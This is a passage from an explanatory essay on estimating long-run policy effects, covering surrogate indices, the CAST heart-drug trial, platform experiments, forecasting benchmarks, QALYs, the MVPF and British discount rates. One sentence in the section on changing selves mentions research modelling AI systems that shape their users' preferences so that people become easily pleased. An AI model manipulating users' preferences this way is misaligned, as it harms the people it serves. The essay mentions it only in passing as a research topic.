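| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index was within 0.3 points of the measured effect, seven and a half years before the trial ended. The naive estimate was nearly double the measured effect and needed more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of it. Staff in Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, which produced a large early effect that later shrank. In the other counties, early work had only partly carried over into later work, so the index scaled the early effect down.

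The test is slightly easier than it looks, because the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average. Without them, the measured effect over the remaining seven and a half years is about 5.3 points and the index implies about 5.0, which is still a very good prediction. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the GAIN data and finds that predictions improve with more quarters and more kinds of measurement.

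However, the counties weren't fully comparable. Employment in Riverside was later about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early record and background. Athey and colleagues had all the results, so they could also check surrogacy directly, and with six quarters of data they found no sign of a problem. Without assuming surrogacy, they calculated that the effect on employment could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. Nearly all the precision of the 6.1-point estimate therefore comes from the assumptions.

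One success doesn't show that the method works in general, and Athey and colleagues don't claim it does. They propose a public library of indices, where researchers would record which early measures have correctly predicted which late outcomes. Evaluators of a new job programme could then use an index that had already worked for several earlier ones.

### Where the index falls short

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran the same kind of test on nine trials in poorer countries. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the final surveys took place between five and twenty years after the programmes began. For each trial, they calculated the true effect, then hid the late outcomes and tried to estimate the effect from earlier surveys.

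The true effects averaged 0.105 SD, and the surrogate estimates were only about half that size. Sophisticated methods hardly helped. A popular machine-learning algorithm did no better than an ordinary regression, and a single well-chosen early measure did almost as well. The most likely explanation for the low estimates is that the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. Adding background information about the participants usually made the estimates worse. Bernard and colleagues suspect that confounding had been pushing the estimates up and partly offsetting the shortfall, so removing some of the confounding lowered them further.

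They suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This is sensible on average, but the errors varied widely and some estimates were too high, so an official can't rely on it for any one programme. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers fitted each index to the control group of the same trial, which almost guarantees comparability. A council using school records from the 1990s would have no such guarantee. It would also need to choose its early measures carefully, because gains at the end of a childhood programme only weakly predicted adult effects in the trials that Hart and colleagues pooled.

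The estimates also look more reliable than they are. Their standard errors were about half those of estimates from the actual long-run outcomes, because a prediction leaves out much of the random variation in people's lives. But a standard error covers only sampling uncertainty, not the possibility that a condition is false.

Job training shows how a condition can fail. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) re-examines Job Corps, a large American programme for disadvantaged young people that was tested in a randomised trial. The programme raised earnings and employment in the fourth year, but a standard surrogate index substantially underestimated both effects. Participants earned less at first because they were in class instead of at work. In ordinary data, low early earnings often indicate that somebody will struggle later, for instance because they have fewer skills, so the index's predictions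 for the trainees were too low.

GAIN and Job Corps both aimed to get people into work, yet early employment was a good guide in one and misleading in the other. This is a problem for the proposed library, because a user must know how a programme is supposed to work, not just what kind of programme it is, to pick the right index.

### Heart drugs and the surrogate paradox

In Job Corps, the index gave the wrong size for the effect. An early measure can also give the wrong direction, as when a treatment improves the measure but harms the patient. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987.

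A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the lower left chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

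CAST tested this on 1,498 patients who had recently had a heart attack. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers gave each patient the drugs openly and looked for those whose extra beats fell by 80–90%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*. By the early measure, then, a drug had already worked for everyone in the comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 of them to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo.

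After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 (3.5%) on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*, 1991). The risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, was 3.6 times as high. The researchers had already stopped this part of the trial early. They continued with a third drug, which also suppressed the extra beats, but had to stop in 1992 because more patients were dying on it (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*).

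A surrogate index would have failed badly here. If old records showed that 10% of patients with frequent extra beats died within a year, compared with 5% of those with few, an index fitted to them would predict that suppressing the beats halves the death rate. But the extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair it. The drugs could also kill by provoking dangerous rhythms, which a count of extra beats did not detect. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to such rhythms, especially in people with heart disease, so a better choice of early measures might have revealed the problem.

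Even with a million old records, the index would have made the same wrong prediction, with a smaller standard error. The researchers found the harm because they counted deaths, and they found it quickly because the deaths came within months. If the drugs had taken thirty years to cause harm, doctors might have kept prescribing them all that time based on the early measure.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly assumed that the trial's result in heart attack survivors also applied to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

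### Tests on online platforms

CAST shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often reversals do happen. Online platforms have more relevant experience than anyone else, because a large platform runs at least 10,000 randomised experiments a year. Typically it shows some users a changed design or ranking and the rest the old version, then compares the two groups after a few days or weeks. The company mostly wants to know what will happen over quarters or years, so it has the council's problem on a smaller scale.

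*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants agreed that an early effect and a later effect usually have the same sign. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same at two weeks as at two months. Researchers at Microsoft looked for a statistically significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction, but found none.

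The size of an effect is less stable. Notification badges on Pinterest raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. The music service Pandora tested how many advertisements listeners would tolerate and found that effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Although reversals are rare, they aren't random. Several of the known cases involve the quality of what people see:

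- Facebook filtered its notifications so that users received only relevant ones. They spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.
- Facebook also removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and after two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Viewing was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

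In each case the better product did worse at first. A company that decided at three weeks would have rejected YouTube's change and might well have dropped Facebook's filter. This is a reason to doubt that the 95% figure applies to schools or public health, where the decisions worth making often make things worse at first and better later. Even at Netflix, ten of the 200 decisions (5%) would have changed with six more weeks of data.

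The participants also thought that the early version of a measure is often hard to beat as a predictor of the later one, such as use in the first week as a guide to use in six months. The naive estimate for GAIN was this kind of predictor, and it was nearly double the true effect. But the platforms mostly care whether two measurements lead to the same decision, and the naive estimate would usually have done so because it and the true effect were both positive. A platform can often launch anything that helps, since a change to a ranking costs little once engineers have written it. A council that pays £1,000 per child also needs to know the size of the benefit, because £600 would not cover the spending and £3,000 would.

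The experts were wary of indices fitted to ordinary user records. Someone with plenty of free time uses a site heavily this week and will probably do so in six months, whatever the company changes. They preferred to learn from past experiments by comparing early and late effects across many of them. But if chance puts keener users in the treated group, both effects will look larger, and the two will seem related even when the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

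Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, developed a method of this kind using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. To predict the effect of a new change on day 55 from its first 20 days, they find the past experiments with the most similar early effects and see how those turned out. The method doesn't need surrogacy, and it relaxes comparability because only the similar experiments have to be comparable. The DoorDash data showed signs that both surrogacy and comparability fail.

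No council could copy this method, because it needs many finished long-run experiments, and even most platforms have too few. Hart and colleagues found 29 for childhood programmes followed into adulthood. The finished experiments are also a biased sample, because companies tend to end an experiment early when the effect is very large in either direction and keep the longest tests for their most important changes. As a result, they know little about how the effects of harmful changes develop. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce, so the claim that reversals are rare rests partly on the experience of people in the industry.

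A relationship learned from old experiments can also stop holding once people act on it. One participant gave the example of a team that learns that use on day 7 predicts use on day 60, and so starts sending notifications every seven days. Once the team makes day-7 use its objective, that measure stops predicting use on day 60.

Above all, "long run" on these platforms means much less than the ten years or more meant here. The Netflix comparison ended at two months, DoorDash's at 55 days, and the longest of the Facebook tests at two years. A user who tires of clickbait can leave within months, so a test of that length can detect the reversal. A child's extra teaching is over by the age of six, and her pay at 35 also depends on what happens in between, including several schools, a first job and perhaps a recession. The platform results are good evidence that early and late effects usually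 agree over a few months, but almost no evidence about whether they agree over thirty years.

### Forecasting by judgement

When there are no suitable records, a government can ask people for their best guess. Some of the only evidence on how such guesses turn out over long periods comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

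Specialists made better forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage over shorter periods. So some knowledge is useful even over decades, and short-range records give some indication of which subjects it helps with. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. Borders rarely move, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right. That strategy would work less well for wages and diets, which change more.

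These were also forecasts of what would happen, not of what a decision would change. An expert could forecast pay in 2056 accurately and still be badly wrong about how much of it is due to extra teaching in 2026.

AI researchers have begun to score language models in a similar way. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Karger, Bastani and colleagues, asks models and people for the probabilities of events that have not yet happened, so the answers can't be in the models' training data. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and lower is better. In the first results, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) clearly beat the best model. By October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test,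 put the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best model at 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. It projected that models would catch up around late 2026.

Even if they have caught up, the results come from questions that resolved within months. Good forecasters improve by making many predictions and quickly finding out which were wrong, but a thirty-year forecast made today can't be scored until 2056. A model might still help gather evidence from old trials or identify a pathway that the council forgot to measure, but its score on next quarter's events can't show how far to trust its estimate of a child's pay at 35. Testing it on the past is also difficult, because if today's model is asked to forecast 2026 from the standpoint of 1996, its training data already covers the years in between.

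## Putting a value on health and childhood

Researchers often state long-run effects in standard deviations (SD), which can't be compared directly with a cost in pounds. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of two integrated early childhood development programs* (Hossain, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) evaluates two parenting programmes for underweight babies and toddlers in rural Bangladesh. An extra $100 of spending raised cognitive scores by an estimated 0.55 SD when mothers and children met in groups of about four pairs, and by 0.95 SD when two pairs met at a time. A health ministry could use these figures to choose between parenting programmes, though cautiously, because each trial had its own control group. Choosing between a parenting programme and a bridge would require a common measure of value, which these figures don't provide.

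### Counting health in QALYs

Health economists combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They score each year of life by the person's health, where 1 is full health and 0 is death, and add up the scores.

The scores usually start with a questionnaire. The most common one, EQ-5D, asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. With three possible answers to each question, it can describe 243 states of health. A formula called a value set, based on the judgements of members of the public, then converts each state into a score.

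The time trade-off is one way to collect those judgements. An interviewer asks people to choose between ten years in some state of ill health and a shorter time, T years, in full health, and changes T until they find the two equally good. The score is T/10. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as ten years of constant pain gives the pain a score of 0.6. States that people consider worse than being dead can score below zero.

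Suppose a treatment would free a patient from that pain for ten years, at a cost of £120,000. The gain is 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs, so each QALY costs £30,000. That falls within the range of £25,000 to £35,000 that NICE, the body that advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, now applies to new medicines. (The sum leaves out discounting, and economists disagree about whether future health should have its own discount rate.)

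### Scoring a child's health

The score is harder to obtain for a ten-year-old patient. Under the international protocol for the children's version of EQ-5D, interviewers ask adults what they would prefer for a hypothetical 10-year-old. In *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (2025), Hoogenboom and Lipman interviewed 100 British adults and found, as earlier researchers had, that they were less willing to give up years of a child's life than years of their own, so children's health states received higher scores.

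This has an odd consequence. If adults would give up only three of the child's ten years to avoid the pain, its score rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The same treatment now gains 3 QALYs at £40,000 each, which is outside NICE's range. Adults who hold back because they consider a child's years precious have made it harder to justify relieving the child's pain. (A treatment that saves the child's life does better, because each year in pain now counts for more.)

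It isn't clear why adults answer this way. Hoogenboom and Lipman tested whether people feel a loss of life more strongly when it is a child's, but correcting for this widened the gap. The answers also depend on the method. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods* inferred scores from choices between pairs of described lives, and adults seemed more willing to accept a shorter life for a 10-year-old to spare the child pain or worry. Researchers have no independent standard for judging which answer is right.

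The obvious alternative is to ask children. The protocol gave three reasons for not doing so, which Hoogenboom, Reckers-Droog and colleagues consider weak in *Nothing about us, without us?* (2025). The first is that children can't vote, but many countries already give them a say in their own medical care. The second is that adults pay for the health service through their taxes, but those adults may still want the money to go to what children care about. The third is that it might be wrong to ask an eight-year-old to compare an illness with being dead, and that young children might misunderstand the task. This is the most serious reason, though researchers can consult children without asking about death.

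Recent studies have worked around this difficulty for teenagers. For an American value set, *Valuing Child Health* (2026) combined choices between health states made by 714 adolescents aged 11 to 17 with those of 1,669 adults. Only the adults answered the time trade-off questions used to place the results on a scale from death, at 0, to full health, at 1. The worst possible state scored 0.079. Rivero-Arias, Campbell and colleagues are using a similar design in Britain, described in *Estimating a UK EQ-5D-Y-3L Value Set Using a Stakeholder-Informed Protocol*, and the 204 adults they interviewed gave the same state an average of −0.159. The British figure is a raw average rather than a finished score, but it suggests that whether a very ill child's life counts as better than death may depend on whom researchers ask and how.

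The children's questionnaire has existed only since 2009, and researchers had produced value sets for just nine countries by 2023, according to *An investigation of age dependency in Dutch and Chinese values for EQ-5D-Y*. Britain still has none, and NICE doesn't recommend a specific measure for children. Anyone there comparing a children's treatment with an adult one therefore has to use either scores designed for adults or scores borrowed from another country.

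### Turning childhood gains into pay

For schooling, economists more often use lifetime earnings, and by this measure a very small effect can be worth a large sum. Suppose annual pay has an SD of £20,000. Hart and colleagues' average adult effect of 0.04 SD, if it applied to pay, would then be worth £800 a year, or £32,000 over a 40-year career before discounting. A fraction of that would cover the council's cost of £1,000 a child. But the likely range of effects for another programme began at zero, so it might have no benefit at all.

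When a programme is old enough, researchers can start from participants' actual earnings. In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (2020), Hendren and Sprung-Keyser do this for students who only just qualified for Florida International University, using an earlier study that compared them with applicants who narrowly missed the required grades. Admission lowered the students' earnings by $10,942 over the first seven years, while many of them were studying, and raised them by $36,369 over the next seven, with both amounts discounted at 3% a year. The data stopped there, when the students were about 33, so Hendren and Sprung-Keyser assumed that those admitted would go on earning 22% more until they were 65, which added another $117,330.

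After tax and tuition fees, admission was worth an estimated $112,844 to each student, but 85% of that was forecast for years not yet observed. A more cautious forecast gave similar results. Still, 14 years of observed earnings is a much firmer basis for a forecast than most childhood programmes have.

When only test scores are available, an analyst can multiply the gain by the usual relation between scores and pay. If people who score one standard deviation higher earn 10% more, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations becomes 1% of lifetime pay, or £10,000 for someone who will earn £1 million. This treats a gain from a programme as if it were a lasting difference between two people. If three quarters of the gain fades out and pay depends on what remains, the benefit is £2,500. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser left out a large literature on school spending and test scores because they had no reliable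 way to make this conversion.

Pay also reflects more than skill. If employers pay women less, a 1% gain might be worth £12,000 to a boy and £8,000 to a girl who learned as much. An appraisal that took these figures literally would favour teaching boys.

### What the government gets back

When a programme raises somebody's pay, part of the gain goes to the government in tax. The marginal value of public funds (MVPF) takes this into account:

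MVPF = beneficiaries' willingness to pay ÷ net cost to government.

Willingness to pay is the most that the beneficiaries would give up, out of their own income, to have the programme. Net cost is the initial spending minus later gains to the public budget, such as higher taxes and lower benefit payments, plus any later losses. If the council's £3,000 benefit includes £200 in extra tax, the children gain £2,800 and the net cost to government falls to £800. The MVPF is 3.5. (The council itself may never see the £200, because most tax goes to the national government.)

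A cash gift that changes nobody's behaviour has an MVPF of 1, because each pound costs the government a pound and is worth a pound to the person who gets it. If a programme raises enough extra tax to cover its whole cost, its MVPF is infinite, even if it helped people only modestly.

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser calculated the MVPF of 133 American policies from the past half-century, including preschools, health insurance, tax cuts and food stamps. Most policies for adults had MVPFs between 0.5 and 2. Direct investments in the health and education of low-income children averaged more than 5, and many paid for themselves. Four large expansions of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, returned an average of $1.78 to the government for every dollar spent on children's cover. College policies that led more people to get a degree also had very high returns, which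 some economists had expected only from spending on the early years.

There were clear exceptions. Job Corps raised earnings in the fourth year, but over 20 years the total gain was only $121 per participant, against a cost of $16,158. Its MVPF was 0.15. At least 14 college policies scored below 2, mostly because the money went to students who would have enrolled anyway.

Estimates for individual programmes are also very uncertain. Perry Preschool has an MVPF of 44, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to infinity, and Abecedarian has one of 12, with an interval that begins slightly below zero. The average for child education is infinite, but it covers only four policies: Perry, Abecedarian, Head Start and a set of reforms that increased school spending. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's wider sample includes lower estimates for the last two, of 2.4 from a randomised trial of Head Start and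 0.65 from a study of school spending in Michigan. Using these instead would reduce the average to about 4.5. That is still well above the usual figure for adults, so the finding that spending on children has higher returns than spending on adults looks more secure than the claim that educating children pays for itself.

García and Heckman object to the MVPF, arguing that it takes the total budget as given and ignores what society loses when the government raises the money. Because taxes change behaviour, conventional cost-benefit analyses often add 30 or 50% to a programme's cost. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser prefer to compare a programme with the particular tax that might pay for it. By their estimate, each dollar raised by the 2013 increase in top tax rates cost taxpayers about $1.16. Spending that dollar on a programme with an MVPF of 5 would therefore give children benefits worth $5 and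 cost rich taxpayers about $1.16. The objection matters more for a programme with an MVPF of 1.2, which may look worthwhile only when the cost of raising the money is ignored.

A low marginal value of public funds (MVPF) doesn't show that a policy is wrong. Expanding a benefit for disabled young people scored 0.76 because the expansion did not recover its cost through higher earnings. But a government may reasonably think that a dollar matters more to these young people than to most other people.

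### What health scores and pay leave out

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser mostly infer what a child would pay for a programme from its effect on her later after-tax income. They acknowledge that this understates the programme's value if students enjoy college for its own sake, and overstates it if graduates earn more only because they work harder. The method omits more when the child is five. An extra hour of teaching each day might raise her pay at 35 but take away an hour of play, and the earnings calculation would not count the lost play.

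Philosophers have argued that such hours matter whatever they lead to. Samantha Brennan (2014), in *The Goods of Childhood and Children's Rights*, lists goods that include unstructured play, time outdoors, physical affection, and friendships with other children. Even for a child who will die at twelve, whose adult earnings no programme can raise, it clearly matters whether she spends her time with friends or alone. Anca Gheaus (2015), in *The "Intrinsic Goods of Childhood" and the Just Society*, agrees that childhood is good in itself but doubts that any of its goods are good only for children, since adults would also benefit from more play and free time.

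QALYs measure some of this. The children's questionnaire asks about worry and sadness, and a child who is too ill to see her friends will have a lower score. But a healthy child who has no friends can still score 1.

One reply is to measure wellbeing directly. The British Treasury's 2021 guidance recommends a unit called the WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. It values each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. If the council's programme raised children's life satisfaction by 0.05 points during six years of primary school, it would produce 0.3 WELLBYs per child, worth £3,900. That is more than the £1,000 cost, even if the benefit vanished by the age of eleven.

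The WELLBY can also change which early gains seem important. In *What Predicts a Successful Life?* (2014), Layard, Clark and colleagues used records of people born in Britain in 1970 and found that a child's emotional health was the best childhood predictor of satisfaction in adulthood, and intellectual development the worst. These correlations suggest that test scores and pay are poor proxies for a satisfying life, but they don't show that a programme to improve emotional health would make anyone happier at 35.

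An effect of 0.05 points is very hard to measure. If answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, a trial would need about 25,000 children in each group. Young children may also not understand the question. An appraiser could easily end up with a precise price per point but no reliable estimate of the number of points to multiply it by. People also judge their lives by what they have learned to expect. Someone brought up to expect little may report a 9, and it is hard to know whether that makes her upbringing a success.

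### When a decision shapes the person who will judge it

Suppose the council must choose between two schools for a child. If she goes to the one strong in music, she will become a musician, rate her life 9 out of 10, and think that life as an engineer would have been a 4. If she goes to the other, which is strong in science, she will become an engineer, rate her life 8, and think that life as a musician would have been a 3. Either way, at 35 she will approve of the council's choice.

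L. A. Paul discusses choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Becoming a parent, for example, can change people's preferences so deeply that their earlier ones are a poor guide to whether they should have children. Schooling adds a further difficulty, because someone else makes the choice for the child who is changed by it.

The council might rely on present preferences, since they are the only ones that exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to grow more conservative, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. Many people feel that she should keep her promise, which suggests that later preferences don't automatically override earlier ones. But the nobleman has considered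 ideals, while a five-year-old's preferences are mostly about immediate things. In practice, the preferences of the child's parents or the council replace hers, even though she is the one who will live with the decision.

Joel Feinberg, in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), proposes limiting adults' power over a child by requiring them to keep her options open until she can choose for herself. This works well against extreme cases, such as refusing to teach a child to read. Claudia Mills, in her reply *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003), argues that nobody can keep every option open. A child who tries ten instruments for a month each won't become a violinist, so even giving her variety closes off some options.

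One reason to rely on later preferences is that the adult will live with the result, but people tend to become attached to the lives they have. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, considers parents who could cure their baby's deafness. If they don't, their grown child may well be glad they didn't, because he values his own life and the people in it. Harman argues that his gladness can be entirely reasonable without showing that the parents chose well.

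In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the preferences a person has at each stage of life, including those the choice would give her. In the example, the musician's 9 would count in favour of the music school and the engineer's 8 in favour of the science school. But this assumes that a 9 from one possible adult means more than an 8 from the other, which is about as hard to establish as it would be for two strangers. Scoring upbringings by later satisfaction also rewards producing people who are easily pleased, a problem that AI researchers have modelled formally for systems that can influence their users' preferences. In Parfit's extreme version, someone gets you addicted to a harmless drug that brings no pleasure, then supplies it every morning for life. You have a strong desire that is satisfied every day, yet your life is no better.

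An objective account of welfare does not require asking either adult, because it holds that some things, such as health, knowledge and close relationships, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. This explains why an upbringing that leaves a woman ill-educated and isolated has gone badly even if she says she is content. In *Facts and Values*, Peter Railton (1986) raises the main objection, that something can hardly be good for a person if she does not care about it at all, even when she is well informed and thinking clearly. Another problem is that a list of such goods may only reflect the tastes of the people who write it, for example a council that ranks science above music.

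The three accounts usually agree about basic teaching and a healthy diet, because almost any adult, musician or engineer, will be glad to be able to read and not to have diabetes. They disagree when the council has to decide how much of a childhood to devote to preparing for one kind of life, and a larger estimate of future earnings does not resolve that disagreement.

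## Comparing benefits now with benefits later

The council's £3,000 comes thirty years after its £1,000. To compare the two, economists convert the later sum into a present value, which is what a future benefit or cost is worth today. The present value depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which the weight given to later benefits and costs falls each year. A change of one percentage point in this rate can decide whether the programme goes ahead.

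### The present-value calculation

For a benefit or cost that arrives t years from now, with a discount rate of r, the formula is

present value = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t.

An appraiser works this out for every year of a proposal and adds up the results. The council's case has only two amounts. The £1,000 cost falls in year 0, so it isn't discounted. At 3%, the £3,000 benefit in year 30 is worth £3,000 ÷ 1.03^30, or £3,000 ÷ 2.427, which is £1,236. The programme is worth £236 more per child than it costs.

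Other rates give very different answers, especially for later dates:

| Discount rate | £3,000 in year 10 | £3,000 in year 30 | £3,000 in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £2,461 | £1,656 | £914 |
| 3% | £2,232 | £1,236 | £509 |
| 3.5% | £2,127 | £1,069 | £381 |
| 7% | £1,525 | £394 | £52 |

The council breaks even when (1 + r)^30 = 3, at a rate of about 3.7%. At a lower rate it should fund the teaching, and at a higher rate the money would do more good elsewhere.

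### The Ramsey rule

The £3,000 already allows for inflation, so inflation isn't a reason to discount it. The usual reasons to discount are that people may be richer in future, so an extra pound does less for them, and that later wellbeing may itself deserve less weight. The Ramsey formula combines these two reasons. It is named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* in 1928.

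The derivation starts by treating social welfare as a sum of the wellbeing that people get from consumption in each year:

W = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1 + δ) + u(c₂)/(1 + δ)² + …

Here cₜ is average consumption in year t, u is the wellbeing it produces, and δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing is given less weight only because it comes later. An extra pound adds less wellbeing the more someone already consumes. Economists often assume that the wellbeing it adds is proportional to c^(−μ), where a higher μ (mu) means that this gain shrinks faster as consumption rises. If μ is 1, a person with twice the consumption gets half as much wellbeing from another pound.

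Now suppose that consumption grows at a yearly rate g. Compared with a pound today, a pound in year t is worth

1 ÷ [(1 + δ)^t × (1 + g)^(μt)].

The discount rate has to give the same weight, 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t, so 1 + r = (1 + δ)(1 + g)^μ. For small percentages this is very nearly

r = δ + μg,

which is the Ramsey rule. The term μg is the wealth effect. With 2% growth, people are 1.81 times as rich after thirty years, so if μ is 1, an extra pound does as much for them as 55p does for people today. If people were going to be poorer, g would be negative, and a later pound could count for more than one now.

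The rule uses average consumption, but the people who benefit from a programme may be richer or poorer than average. Appraisers can correct for this with a welfare weight, which counts a pound for more when it goes to someone poorer. If μ is 1.25, a pound counts about 2.4 times as much for someone on half the average income as for someone on the average income. If the council's pupils were on half the average income at 35, their £3,000 would count as more than £7,000 before discounting, which is a bigger difference than most plausible changes to the discount rate would make.

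### How the British rate fell from 3.5% to 3%

From 2003 the British government discounted most benefits and costs in the first thirty years at 3.5%. It took δ as 0.5%, μ as 1 and g as 2%, the average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999, so δ + μg came to 2.5%. The other 1% was an allowance for catastrophic risk, L.

HM Treasury commissioned a new review of the discount rate after critics complained that the rate was unfair to large schemes with benefits far in the future. In June 2026, the economists Freeman and Groom recommended 3% in their *Green Book Discount Rate Review*. This combines a risk-free rate of 2%, for benefits that are certain to arrive, with an extra 1% for risk.

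For the risk-free part, they kept δ at 0.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and cut g to 1.5%, because the old growth figure was out of date. They also subtracted 0.5% for rare disasters such as very deep recessions. This adjustment lowers the rate because money set aside now would be especially valuable if society became much poorer. The sum is

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

Freeman and Groom warn against taking this number literally because the model behind it is very simple. They compared it with the yield on inflation-protected British government bonds (1.7% to 2.2%, depending on the length of the loan), their own survey and rules in other countries. They settled on 2%.

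The extra 1% is the same size as the old L but has a different justification, which is whether a project pays off in good times or bad. Suppose the £3,000 is an average of £4,500 if the economy booms and £1,500 if it slumps, with equal chances. If an extra pound is worth 80p to people in a boom and £1.20 in a slump, the benefit is worth £2,700, less than a guaranteed £3,000. A project that instead pays £1,500 in a boom and £4,500 in a slump is worth £3,300. Most public projects pay off somewhat more when the economy does well, so Freeman and Groom give them a higher discount rate.

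They recommend a lower rate, 1.5%, for what they call social insurance projects, which protect society from severe shocks and bring benefits mostly when things go badly. Examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. At 1.5%, an expected benefit of £3,000 in year 30 has a present value of £1,919. A department would need the Treasury's permission to use this rate. This seems wise, since many departments could describe their work as insurance.

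The 1% risk premium is the least certain part of the total. A model based on wellbeing supports about 0.5%, while evidence from financial markets points to 1.9%. Freeman and Groom chose a figure between the two, close to what their survey respondents suggested. Using the market figure would raise the total to 3.9% and reduce the value of the council's benefit to £952, and the programme would fail.

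The risk-free rate is uncertain too. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range for each parameter except δ, for which they allow either 0 or 0.5%. The lowest values together give a risk-free rate of 0%, and the highest give about 3.1%. The parameters are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, but the spread is wide enough to reverse many decisions.

Even so, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop testing how results change with the discount rate. They argue that present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that every department should use the same rate. A single rate stops a department from choosing whichever one makes its favourite project look good, but without the tests, ministers can't see how much a close decision depends on a disputed number. As a partial remedy, Freeman and Groom recommend that officials publish the undiscounted benefits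 and costs of intergenerational projects year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately.

The old L covered existential risk, individual deaths and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. Freeman and Groom's review also recommends moving obsolescence into the forecast of benefits. If there is a 10% chance that employers will no longer value what the council teaches, the expected benefit falls from £3,000 to £2,700, which has a present value of £1,112 at a 3% discount rate. An appraiser who made the same correction under the old rules would have counted part of the risk twice.

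### What is in force

HM Treasury changed its approach to discounting in an update to the *Green Book* on 28 October 2026. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, the headline rate is now 3%, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the change in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The university's announcement doesn't list the eight recommendations that ministers didn't accept in full, so it doesn't show whether the Treasury adopted the 1.5% rate for social insurance, the new rates for later decades or the proposal to end the separate rate for health.

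For the council, the lower headline rate raises the net gain from £69 to £236 per child. The value of the benefit rises by only 16%, so the change matters most for proposals that were close to breaking even.

### Lower rates for distant years

The *Green Book* has used lower discount rates for distant years since 2003, and many other governments have copied this. The following table compares the old schedules with those that Freeman and Groom proposed. The old schedules are from *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, official guidance for flood and coastal projects.

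| Schedule | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old standard rate | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Old health rate | 1.5% | 1.286% | 1.071% |
| Proposed standard rate | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Proposed social insurance rate | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

These are forward rates, so each applies only to the years in its column. The proposed standard schedule discounts a benefit in year 60 at 3% a year for the first thirty years and 2.5% a year for the next thirty. A £3,000 benefit in that year has a present value of £589, a third more than the £440 under the old schedule. This percentage increase is about twice the one in year 30.

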